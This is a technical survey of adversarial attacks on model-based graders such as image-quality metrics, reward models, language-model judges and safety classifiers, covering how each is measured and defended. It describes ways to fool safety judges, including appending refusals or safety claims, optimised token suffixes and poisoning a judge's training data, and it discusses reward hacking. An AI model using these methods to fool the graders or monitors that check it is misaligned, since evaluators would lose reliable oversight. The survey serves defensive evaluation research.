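# Adversarial robustness of model-based graders used in AI evaluation

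## What model-based graders are and how they are attacked

A model-based grader is a trained model that predicts the score, class or preference a human rater would give an output. Developers of image software, video encoders and language models use graders in place of human raters because human ratings take time and money, and a project may need far more than it could collect. A grader's adversarial robustness is the degree to which its predictions remain accurate when a person or an automatic process has shaped the input to raise the score without raising the quality.

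Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, models that name the object in a picture, and later on graders. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2024) reported that hardly anyone had yet studied defences for such metrics. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews language models that act as judges, using 45 works selected from 863 screened.

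### Four kinds of grader

An image-quality metric takes an image and returns a number that predicts how good it looks. A full-reference metric compares the image with the original, a reduced-reference metric uses partial information about the original, and a no-reference metric uses only the image itself. The metric tries to predict the mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating that human viewers gave the image. Collecting these ratings takes a lot of labour. For *KonIQ-10k*, Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019) gathered 1.2 million ratings of 10,073 images from 1,459 crowd workers, or about 120 ratings per image. The metric they trained predicted the averages about as well as nine human ratings per image would have. No-reference metrics suit generated images and phone snapshots, which have no original, but *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) points out that attackers can exploit the missing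 reference.

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and also returns one number. Developers usually make one from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Human raters never supply that number. They compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and training fits the scores to their choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

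1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time, a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts: adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trains a reward model of this type on human preference pairs, treats the score as a proxy for the quality of an answer. The pairs do not always come from people. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mentions language-model judgements as another source, and a reward model trained on those can inherit the judge's mistakes. There is also a newer design, the generative reward model, which writes a critique of the answer and derives the score from it; *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains both designs.

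A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. It receives one or more answers along with instructions, scoring criteria, and sometimes a few worked examples. It can score a single answer, state a preference between two, or rank several, and it may add a written rationale. A general-purpose model can do this without further training, so human ratings often come in only afterwards, when researchers measure how closely the judge's verdicts match human preferences, as Al Masoud and colleagues describe.

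A safety classifier takes a language model's output, often with the prompt that led to it, and returns a class such as safe or unsafe. Its developers check it against labels, typically from human annotators, and most want to avoid passing harmful output as safe. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested several safety classifiers, including WildGuard, Llama Guard and the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. Among these, accuracy on ordinary inputs was a poor guide to robustness. WildGuard performed best on ordinary inputs but was far more vulnerable than Llama Guard when an attacker could modify the output being judged. The HarmBench classifier held up best against attacks but lost a good deal of accuracy when only the style of the text changed.

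### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write f(x) for the score that a grader gives to an input x. The attacker looks for a changed input x′ that solves

maximise f(x′) subject to ρ(x′, x) ≤ ε,

where ρ measures the distance between the two inputs and ε is the largest distance allowed. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of Image Quality*, a benchmark of 25 defences for image-quality metrics, use this form and divide f by the range of the metric's scores, so that results for different metrics are comparable. An attacker who wants a low score flips the sign.

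The purification study by Gushchin and colleagues counts an attack as successful only if the score goes up and the visual quality does not. Without this constraint, replacing a blurred photograph with a sharp one would count as an attack, even though the sharp one deserves the higher score.

For images, researchers can set the limit in several ways. The l∞ norm caps the largest change to any single pixel value; with ε = 2/255, each value may move by two of the 255 steps between none and full brightness. The l2 norm measures the total size of the perturbation as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The l0 norm counts how many pixels changed. These norms can rank the same changes very differently. A colour image of 512 by 384 pixels, the size in the 2024 benchmark, has 589,824 values. Shifting every value by 2/255, which few viewers would notice, gives an l2 distance of about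 6.0 if full brightness is 1. Turning a single black pixel white gives about 1.7, although a viewer might well spot it.

Such norms match human vision poorly, so some attacks use a similarity measure to limit how much the image changes. Common choices are SSIM, which compares local structure, and PSNR, which is based on the average squared error. Other attacks do not limit pixel changes at all. For example, recolouring an image can alter nearly every pixel by a large amount and still produce a natural-looking photograph.

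Text has no equally clean limit, because words are discrete and there is no small step from one to the next. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since inserting "not" reverses an answer while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. Researchers mostly limit the type of change instead, for example to a short added phrase, inserted symbols or new formatting. Al Masoud and colleagues describe work by Raina and colleagues (2024) in which adding a phrase of as few as four words to any text led judges to give top scores. They also review a study by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which inputs with almost no content earned false approvals in up to 80 to 90% of cases. Such inputs leave hardly any original x from which to measure a distance.

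### Who attacks, and why

The most obvious attacker is a benchmark entrant. Organisers often publish their scoring metric so that others can reproduce the results, which lets entrants optimise submissions against it. Search engines are another target. Gushchin and colleagues note in the defence benchmark that Microsoft's Bing has used image-quality metrics in ranking results, which gives anyone who wants traffic a reason to inflate their images' scores.

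A person who submits text to an automated review, such as an essay for grading or code for approval, normally controls only that text, which limits how far the attack can go. In experiments that Al Masoud and colleagues summarise, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) found that attacks on the judge's own instructions succeeded more often than attacks hidden in submitted content, by 15 percentage points on average. Someone with deeper access can corrupt the grader itself. Tong and colleagues (2025), in work covered by the same review, tripled an adversary's score by poisoning 1% of a judge's training data. The formula does not describe this kind of attack, because it keeps f fixed and changes only x.

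Training can also exploit a grader without anyone intending it. When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they adjust it step by step towards answers that earn a higher reward. If some poor answers earn a high reward, the adjustments also move the model towards those, which is called reward hacking. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found low-quality answers, unlike the training data, that even large, state-of-the-art reward models scored highly. Similarly, developers who include a quality metric in the training objective of a super-resolution model, which enlarges images and fills in detail, can end up with visible artefacts that the metric scores well.

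### Video encoders tuned to a metric

Video compression is an everyday example. VMAF (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion) is a full-reference metric from Netflix that computes several features of a frame and combines them with a regression fitted to MOS. *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a Netflix memo (Li, 2020), traces the metric's weakness to two of these features. The first estimates a gain g, the factor by which local contrast differs from the original. Compression blurs the frame and brings g below 1. Sharpening or extra contrast can push g above 1 (multiplying every pixel by 1.5 gives a g of 1.5), and the feature can then exceed its value for an untouched frame. The second feature, which measures lost detail, behaves similarly. Moderate sharpening can please viewers, but VMAF overestimates quality even when an encoder sharpens too much.

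Netflix's remedy was a variant called VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which caps g at 1 and limits the second feature similarly. Li scored one frame of a test clip with both versions, without the usual ceiling of 100. The last two rows come from libaom, an open-source AV1 encoder to which Google had added a mode called tune=vmaf.

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
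| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast raised by histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed, no tuning | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with tune=vmaf | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The tuned version scores almost ten points higher under VMAF but almost six points lower under VMAF NEG. This comparison uses a single frame, but Li also found on two datasets of compressed video that the cap did not change how well the metric agreed with human ratings.

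The cap limited this manipulation but did not prevent it. Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021), in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, searched for the settings of ordinary filters that raised the score most. They increased VMAF by up to 218.8% and VMAF NEG by up to 23.6%, though the average gain on VMAF NEG was only about 6%. They then asked 114 people to compare versions of six videos. The viewers chose the original over a processed version in 58.3% of direct comparisons, even though processing had raised VMAF by 46% on average. They did rank one filter, a form of tone mapping, above the original, so some of the score gains matched viewers' preferences.

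Encoder developers began tuning for the hardened metric as well. A libaom code change, AOMedia's *Add tune=vmaf_neg mode*, lets users tune for VMAF NEG directly, and Debian's manual page for the encoder lists both modes. SVT-AV1, another AV1 encoder, added a VMAF mode in version 4.2.0 in July 2026, intended to use about 15% less data at the same VMAF score, according to the changelog in NewReleases' *gitlab AOMediaCodec/SVT-AV1 v4.2.0* (2026). Routine names in the project's GitLab commit list (2026) indicate that this mode also applies a sharpening filter. Developers document all of this openly, and an engineer may use it in good faith, but anyone who compares a tuned encoder with an untuned one by VMAF alone is partly measuring the sharpening.

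### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the grader's weights and gradients. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel value to raise the score, so the attacker can take small steps in that direction and stop at the limit. Nine of the fourteen attacks in the 2024 defence benchmark are white-box. Similar optimisation works on text but takes more effort, because the attacker must turn each step back into actual words. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues (2024) reached success rates of 89 to 99% against language-model judges with an optimised insertion.

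In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the grader's outputs. The attacker can try many changes and keep those that raise the score, as Siniukov and colleagues did to tune their filters. The attacker can also build the attack on a model they own and hope it also works on the grader. Raina and colleagues found their short phrases on a small open model, and the phrases worked on larger ones, including GPT-3.5. Closed models were harder to attack in Maloyan and Namiot's experiments, where attacks succeeded 50 to 68% of the time on open models and 27 to 44% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Both closed models are now old, and the gap may not hold for their successors.

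An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. If the defender cleans each image before scoring it, the adaptive attacker treats the cleaning step and the metric as one function and optimises against it. In the 2024 benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues found that mirroring the image was among the best defences when the attacker was unaware of it, but among the worst when the attacker took it into account.

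Defences come in three families. Randomized smoothing scores many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. This can yield a certificate, which is a proven bound on how much the output can change when the input changes by no more than a stated amount. Adversarial training trains the grader on inputs crafted to fool it. Purification transforms an input before scoring to remove an attack. The related practice for text is screening out suspicious inputs before they reach the grader.

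### Why the correct answer moves

All three families came from work on classifiers, where the defender has the advantage of knowing the right answer before anyone runs the attack. A photograph of a cat with faint noise added is still a photograph of a cat, and a defence works if the classifier labels it as one. In image quality assessment, the same noise may make the image look worse, in which case the old MOS no longer applies and nobody has collected a new one. Gushchin and colleagues, in their purification study, give this as one reason why research on defending metrics has lagged behind.

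In practice, researchers use the grader's own score before the attack, f(x), as the target for a defence. In a hypothetical example, viewers rate an image at 60 and the metric gives it 63. An attack raises the score to 90 and leaves a slight grain, for which viewers would now rate the image at 55. A defence that brings the score back to 63 has undone the attack perfectly by the usual measure, but that score is eight points too high for the attacked image. This gap is a real problem, and it also arises in adversarial training, where developers need labels for attacked images. If the defence cleans the image first, the cleaned image is a third version to consider, because cleaning can blur detail or remove flaws in the original that the metric should count.

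A classifier's internal scores can also change quite a lot before it picks the wrong class. But when a quality metric ranks ten similar encoders, a shift of a point or two can reorder them.

Language graders face a similar difficulty. Adding a sentence to an answer changes it, and a rater might fairly give the new version a lower score. Safety classifiers also present this difficulty, even though a dangerous instruction stays dangerous with a polite paragraph attached. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) contrasts them with the simple classification tasks on which researchers can assess robustness directly, and cites work in which language models fooled safety classifiers with deceptive answers that sounded harmful. Someone has to check the content of such an answer to find out whether it is dangerous.

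## How the robustness of a grader is measured

For image-quality metrics, researchers measure how much an attack changes the score and whether the metric still ranks images as people do. For safety classifiers and language-model judges, they mostly count wrong verdicts. In both cases, the result depends on which answer the researcher treats as correct.

### Score shift

Let x be an original image, x′ its attacked version, P a defence that cleans an image before scoring, and R the range of the metric's scores. In the 2024 benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues average the score shift over n images:

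D = (100% / n) · Σ |f(P(x′ᵢ)) − f(xᵢ)| / R.

Without a defence, P leaves the image unchanged and D measures the full effect of the attack. Dividing by R makes a shift of 5 points on a 100-point scale count the same as a shift of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark defines R as the largest difference between the scores of any two possible images, so no shift should exceed 100%. The range used in practice must have been narrower, because the average shift for one defence under adaptive attack was 110%.

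A small percentage change in score can be large compared with the range of scores that ordinary inputs receive. If ordinary photographs all score between 40 and 60 on a 100-point metric, a shift of 10% of the scale is half the gap between the worst and the best.

The absolute value in the formula also hides the direction of the error. A score that is 10 points too high counts the same as one that is 10 points too low, although only the inflated score helps a cheating contestant. Other researchers keep the sign. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, attacked 15 metrics without defences, and the accompanying leaderboard from MSU (Lomonosov Moscow State University) lists the absolute and relative gain in score. It also lists two distances, Wasserstein and energy, which compare the distribution of scores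 before and after the attack. These distances can miss changes to individual scores. If two images swap scores, the distribution stays the same and both distances are zero. *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* (2024) proposes an integral measure. Because papers use so many different measures, their results are often hard to compare.

D also charges a defence for anything it does to the scores of clean images. To separate this from the attack, Gushchin and colleagues compute the shift against the purified original as well:

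D_P = (100% / n) · Σ |f(P(x′ᵢ)) − f(P(xᵢ))| / R.

Suppose the cleaning step slightly blurs every image, attacked or not, and so lowers every score by 8 points out of 100. Then D is 8% and D_P is zero. This offset doesn't matter to a developer who puts all images through the same cleaning step, but it distorts comparisons with older published scores.

Judged by D_P alone, however, a useless defence can appear perfect. If a defence replaces every image with the same grey square, the attacked and original images get identical scores and D_P is zero, although those scores no longer measure anything.

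The benchmark guards against this with a measure of how closely the cleaned image resembles the original:

Q = (1/n) · Σ [SSIM(P(x′ᵢ), xᵢ) + PSNR(P(x′ᵢ), xᵢ) / 40].

The grey square would score badly on this measure. Some harmless defences also score badly, because SSIM and PSNR compare the two images position by position. A mirrored photograph looks no worse to a viewer, but in the 2024 results mirrored images averaged 0.55, while attacked images without any cleaning averaged 1.93. Gushchin and colleagues acknowledge that Q does not work properly for flips, crops and rotations.

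### Agreement with human ratings

Neither D nor D_P involves a human rating. A metric whose scores never moved would have a perfect shift of zero even if it preferred blurred photographs to sharp ones. One remedy is to measure the error against MOS,

E = (1/n) · Σ |f(P(x′ᵢ)) − yᵢ|,

where yᵢ is the MOS of the original image and the metric uses the same scale. This mixes the metric's ordinary error with the effect of the attack. If a metric rates an image 10 points too low and an attack raises the score by 10, E falls to zero and the attack appears to have improved the metric. Giving E for the clean images too helps to expose such cases. The MOS still belongs to the original, though, and not to the attacked version.

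Researchers more often use the rank correlation (SROCC), which does not need a common scale. When no two images tie, it is

SROCC = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between an image's rank by MOS and its rank by the metric. The 2024 benchmark computes it once for cleaned originals and once for cleaned attacked images. Without a defence, the seven metrics averaged 0.75 on clean images and 0.45 on attacked ones. The clean figure shows what a defence costs honest users. If a detector could pick out the attacked images beforehand, only those would need cleaning and the honest ones would avoid that cost.

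Rank correlation is unaffected by changes that preserve the order, so it can stay high even when scores shift a lot. It also averages over the whole list, so it is poor at detecting a single cheat. If a metric ranks 100 images perfectly and an attacker lifts the worst one to first place, that image moves 99 places and the others move one place each, so Σ d² is 9,900 and the SROCC is still 0.94. The benchmark attacks every image in the list, whereas a contestant normally controls only their own submissions.

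### The 2024 benchmark of defences

Gushchin and colleagues tested defences on no-reference metrics, which they consider easier to attack than full-reference ones. They sorted the images in KonIQ-10k into ten clusters by amount of detail, colourfulness and mean opinion score, drew 100 at random from each cluster, and attacked seven metrics on the resulting 1,000 images.

The nine white-box attacks differ in what they may change. Several make small changes to pixels throughout the image, one mainly changes edges, and others recolour the picture or bend it slightly. One computes a single pattern in advance and adds it to every image. Of the five black-box attacks, one changes a few pixels and another changes a small patch. The benchmark includes weak, medium and strong settings for each attack, adjusted to be roughly comparable across attacks. This produced over 215,000 attacked images.

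The 25 defences are 17 purification methods, 6 certified methods, and two versions of adversarial training that differ in how they relabel attacked images. For certified defences, the benchmark also reports the size of the proven bound and how often the method abstains from answering. Adversarial training takes so much computation that Gushchin and colleagues tried it on only two of the seven metrics.

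In the non-adaptive tests, the attack targets the metric alone, and the defence is then applied to the resulting image. In the adaptive tests, the attack maximises f(P(x′)) using the gradients of both the defence and the metric. This requires a defence with usable gradients. Ordinary JPEG compression has none because it rounds its values, so the benchmark has no adaptive result for it and includes a differentiable imitation, DiffJPEG. With randomised defences, such as random noise, the gradient changes from run to run, and an attacker who averages it over many runs can adapt much better than one who uses a single run. A good adaptive result therefore shows only that a defence withstood the adaptive attacks the researchers tried.

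Gushchin and colleagues tried five settings for each purification method with an adjustable strength and reported the one with the highest SROCC on attacked images. Choosing a setting on the same images that supply the result tends to make the defence look better than it is. The benchmark's averages also cover very different cases. Undefended metrics shifted by 60% of their range on average, with a spread of plus or minus 57 points across metrics and attacks.

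Sample size is a bigger concern. Black-box attacks need many queries, so Gushchin and colleagues ran them on 50 images. For certified defences, which score many noisy copies of each input, they used only 10. By a standard approximation, a rank correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.78 when measured on 1,000 images, and about 0.2 to 0.9 when measured on 10. Averaging over several metrics and attacks reduces some of the noise, but it adds no new images. The comparison between certified methods and the rest is therefore much less reliable than the comparison among purification methods. Gushchin and colleagues list their use of a single dataset as a limitation, and they did not test whether an attack designed against one defence also works on another.

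Gushchin and colleagues presented a later edition at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. It covers 30 defences and nine metrics. According to their project page, it uses four image collections, one of which consists of generated images, and includes a study with more than 60,000 viewer votes. In April 2026 the public leaderboard (MSU, 2024) still offered only non-adaptive results for purification, and its only news item was the alpha release of 30 June 2024.

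### Flipped verdicts

For a grader that returns a verdict, the simplest measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that receive the verdict the attacker wants. The rate includes inputs that would have received that verdict without the attack. If a safety classifier already labels 30% of harmful answers safe and the attack success rate is 40%, the attack may have added only 10 percentage points.

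Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, avoids this by starting from the harmful answers that a judge correctly flags. The flip rate is

flip rate = (flagged harmful answers that the judge calls safe after the attack) / (all flagged harmful answers).

When the flip rate counts only verdicts the judge originally got right, a high rate reflects the attack and not the judge's ordinary mistakes. But a judge that misses most harmful answers has few correct verdicts to flip. In Gao's experiments, one small model recognised only 16 of 270 harmful answers, so its flip rate of 100% was calculated from those 16 alone.

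The flip rate also leaves out harmless answers, so it can't distinguish a judge that approves everything from one that reverses its verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* includes a test of Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge, with added text that declares the answer safe. The attack reversed most of the judge's verdicts. The share of harmful answers the judge missed rose from 6% to 90%, and the share of harmless answers it called harmful rose from 16% to 90%.

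### How a judge's errors change a published success rate

Attack success rates also appear in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. In this research, the attack targets the model being tested, and a safety judge (a safety classifier or a language-model judge) decides whether the model's answer is harmful. Published rates often cover thousands of answers that no person has read, so the judge's errors carry over into the rates.

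Two error rates matter. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that the judge calls harmful, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful answers that it calls harmless. If a is the true success rate, the judge will report

reported rate = (1 − FNR) · a + FPR · (1 − a).

*Know Thy Judge* measured a false positive rate of 22% and a false negative rate of 12% for the HarmBench classifier, on 50 harmless and 50 harmful answers. Suppose a jailbreak works on 100 of 1,000 requests, a true success rate of 10%. At these error rates, the classifier flags 88 of the 100 harmful answers and 198 of the 900 harmless ones, so the reported success rate is 28.6%. If a new defence halves the true rate to 5%, the classifier flags 44 harmful and 209 harmless answers. The reported rate falls only to 25.3%, and readers would conclude that the defence does very little.

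For a strong jailbreak, the classifier instead understates the success rate. If the true rate were 80%, the measured rate would be 74.8%. With these error rates, the classifier overstates true rates below about 65% and understates those above it.

The formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

This correction works only if the error rates hold for the answers being graded. Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* use a simpler one, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. But precision depends on how common harmful answers are. In a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the classifier in the example has a precision of 80%, and the correction turns 28.6% into 22.9%, still more than twice the true rate. Among the 1,000 answers of the example, its precision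 is only 31%. Multiplying by that gives 8.8%, which is close to the true rate and falls short only by the harmful answers that the classifier missed. As Gao notes, a precision correction cannot fix low recall, where recall is the share of harmful answers that a judge finds (1 − FNR).

A judge's error rates can also differ between attacks, which may lead it to rank them wrongly, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out. Suppose jailbreak A truly succeeds 30% of the time and jailbreak B 20%, and the judge misses 12% of the harmful answers from each. If the judge's false positive rate is 5% on A but 22% on B, because B produces odd, garbled answers, the measured success rates will be 29.9% for A and 35.2% for B.

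Repeated attempts make it more likely that a jailbreak will be wrongly counted as successful. Many evaluations count a jailbreak as successful if the judge flags any one of K answers. If all K answers are harmless and each has an independent chance f of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f at 1%, that is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Best-of-N, a jailbreak method that repeatedly tries random variations of a prompt, can make up to 10,000 attempts.

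Gao's data show how much the choice of judge can matter. Gao ran four openly available judges on 596 answers from the validation set of the HarmBench classifier, each labeled by three people. The last column of the table is calculated from Gao's precision and recall figures. The true rate, based on the majority of the human labels, was 45%.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
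|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The classifier had an advantage because its developers built this dataset to validate it. The other three are small general-purpose models that Gao ran with a short, untuned prompt, so a better prompt might have raised their recall. Stronger judges may do much better, but Gao did not test any closed frontier models.

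Even the true rate of successful jailbreaks depends on what counts as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six evaluation methods, includes partly successful jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise counts partial compliance, and it labels an answer as harmful even if its instructions would not work. A judge that labels answers by whether they are useful to a criminal would produce different labels without being wrong.

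### Judges on unfamiliar answers

A judge's error rates can change even when nobody is trying to fool it. *Know Thy Judge* tested this by having a language model rewrite the same 100 answers as a list, a news report or a story. People then labelled the rewritten answers afresh and agreed with the original labels in at least 99% of cases. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories, a rise of 0.24 in its false negative rate. Llama Guard instead flagged more of the harmless answers when they were rewritten as stories. All four judges in the study were slightly more accurate on lists. With only 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, differences of one or two mean little, but the rise from 6 to 18 is harder to attribute to chance.

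This kind of shift is common in jailbreak research, because each language model has its own style and a jailbreak can leave the answer garbled or evasive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines how judges perform under these conditions, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. Four open models answered the requests, which were posed either directly or through one of four jailbreak methods. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

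They gave only 1,437 of these answers a 3 or higher, the study's threshold for harm, so about 78% of the flagged answers were false alarms. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts and description of the ratings fit this reading.) Four other judges then classified a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful. Their accuracy averaged between 50 and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The HarmBench classifier, for example, scored 45% on direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on direct requests to the larger Gemma model.

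Changing the threshold at which a judge calls an answer harmful did not help much. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the jailbreak. Combining judges did not reliably help either, because they made many of the same mistakes, and on some requests almost all of them were wrong.

These figures cover only the difficult cases from a jailbreak experiment. Most jailbreak attempts end in a plain refusal, which almost any judge recognises. StrongREJECT had filtered those out before anyone labelled an answer, so they did not raise the judges' scores. Because of this filter, the study cannot show how much harm StrongREJECT missed. Its finding on false alarms is stronger, because wrongly flagged answers inflate the success rate. In one comparison, correcting for precision moved Best-of-N from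 the highest success rate to the lowest. The study recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before calling a jailbreak successful.

Other checks have found much better agreement. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), staff labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand, and a combination of three automatic evaluators agreed with their labels on 89% of them. The evaluators erred in the opposite direction from those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Their false-positive rate was below 5% for every model tested, but they missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11% in cyber security. The staff were not subject experts, which may matter most in a field like biology.

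*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports agreement of 94% and 98% for two judges of attacks on software agents. Their task was easier because they had to determine whether an agent had carried out a specific, observable action. All of their errors were false alarms, though.

Clear instructions do not always help a judge. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges new context or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when it conflicted with their existing standard of safety. A company with unusual rules, such as a medical service that has to discuss overdoses, could therefore get verdicts that don't follow those rules.

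### Attacks aimed at the judge

Some jailbreak methods unintentionally exploit the judge. GCG-REINFORCE, one of the methods in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, adjusts its prompts according to a judge's score, which can lead it to answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful, much as reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model. Best-of-N has a similar effect through repetition.

A deliberate attack on a safety judge usually aims for the opposite error. It makes harmful answers look safe so that a model passes a safety test, which lowers the published success rate. *Know Thy Judge* simulated such attacks by leaving the harmful content in place and adding a claim that the answer is safe, a long refusal after the answer, or refusals both before and after it. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each judge missed.

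| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten as stories | Worst of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

The last two columns rank the judges differently, so a test with unfamiliar styles cannot replace a test with deliberate attacks. The strength of the attack also matters. The HarmBench classifier missed 94% when the added text exceeded 8,000 characters.

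Gao tried four similar additions, none of which changed the harmful text. At least one of them flipped the verdict in 57% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and 100% for Qwen2.5-3B. A single sentence of refusal at the start was enough to flip the verdict in 39 to 88% of cases. The HarmBench classifier's verdict flipped in only 3.4% of cases.

But the classifier was vulnerable to a white-box attack. Gao used its gradients to find a string of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) to add to each answer that would make the verdict "harmful" less likely. This flipped the verdict on 21 of 30 answers that the classifier had confidently and correctly flagged (70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 86%). Gao allowed only 50 optimisation steps, far fewer than such attacks normally use, so a determined attacker could probably do better. The attack is realistic because anyone can download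 the classifier's weights.

Two people independently labelled 80 of the flipped answers to check that they were still harmful. They agreed on 75, and after a review of the other five, all 80 were judged to still contain the harmful content. In two of the five disagreements, the refusal at the start of the answer had misled the human annotator too.

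## Randomized smoothing and certified bounds on a score

Randomized smoothing comes with a theorem that bounds how far the combined result for many noisy copies of an input can move, whereas tests against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger attack. The theorem assumes nothing about the grader's internal workings, so the method can be used with any image-quality metric or classifier. It takes a lot of computing time and, for quality metrics, reduces accuracy considerably.

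### A vote over noisy copies

Researchers first developed smoothing for classifiers. To classify an image x, the defender makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class and pB the probability that it receives the runner-up. The vote then has the same winner for every image within an l2 distance of

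R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.2, the two terms are 0.84 and −0.84, and R is about 0.21.

The formula works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the winning class from the other, and the attack moves the cloud straight towards it. If 80% of the cloud lies on the winning side, its centre is 0.84 standard deviations from the boundary, which is a distance of 0.21. Once the attack has moved the centre that far, the vote is tied.

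The defender cannot compute pA exactly, so they estimate it from a sample. In the usual practice, which Voráček (2024) describes in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, the defender runs the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of the input, calculates a lower confidence bound for pA that is too high with a probability of at most 0.001, and assumes that all remaining votes went to the runner-up. The radius then simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the lower bound for pA is below one half, the procedure abstains. The certificate therefore has a small chance of error. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, and smoothing does not make the original classifier any harder to fool.

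The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100 copies receive the same class, the lower bound for pA is only 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 3.8σ. A developer who finds the sample too small cannot simply add copies and test again, because the first test has already used up the permitted chance of error. Voráček solves this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid together, so the developer can check after each copy and stop as soon as the answer is clear.

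To use this method on a quality metric, the developer has to turn the metric's scores into classes. For the 2024 benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues divided each metric's range into ten equal segments and added one class below the range and one above it. The certificate guarantees only that the class stays the same. Within a segment, the score can still change by up to a tenth of the range, and two encoders two points apart on a 100-point scale will often fall in the same class. If an image scores close to a boundary, the votes split between two classes and the image gets a very small radius or none.

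### The median of noisy scores

Smoothing can also work on the scores themselves. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) compares methods that combine the noisy scores using the mean, a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest scores, or the median. The certificates for the two means require scores with known limits, but the certificate for the median does not, because a few extreme scores hardly affect the median.

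Median smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2020 for object detection, gives a lower and an upper bound. For any attack with an l2 size of at most ε, the median stays between two percentiles of the noisy scores:

lower bound = percentile Φ(−ε/σ), upper bound = percentile Φ(ε/σ).

At ε/σ = 0.5 these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The reasoning is similar to that for classes. Before the attack, 69% of the noisy scores lie below the 69th percentile. An attack that moves the image by half a standard deviation of the noise can reduce this share to 50% at worst, so the median score after the attack cannot exceed the original 69th percentile.

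Suppose the noisy scores of a photograph have a median of 60 and a 69th percentile of 64. An attack with ε/σ = 0.5 cannot raise the photograph's smoothed score above 64. For an attack twice as large, the bound is the 84th percentile, and for one four times as large, the 98th. The defender also has to allow for sampling error, which raises the upper bound at ε/σ = 0.5 from the 69th to about the 72nd percentile with the settings in *FS-IQA* (2,000 copies and 99.9% confidence).

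The certified bounds are narrow when the grader gives similar scores to noisy copies of the same input, even if those scores disagree with human ratings. A report that gives a certificate should therefore also give the rank correlation between the scores and human ratings.

### Certified defences in the 2024 benchmark

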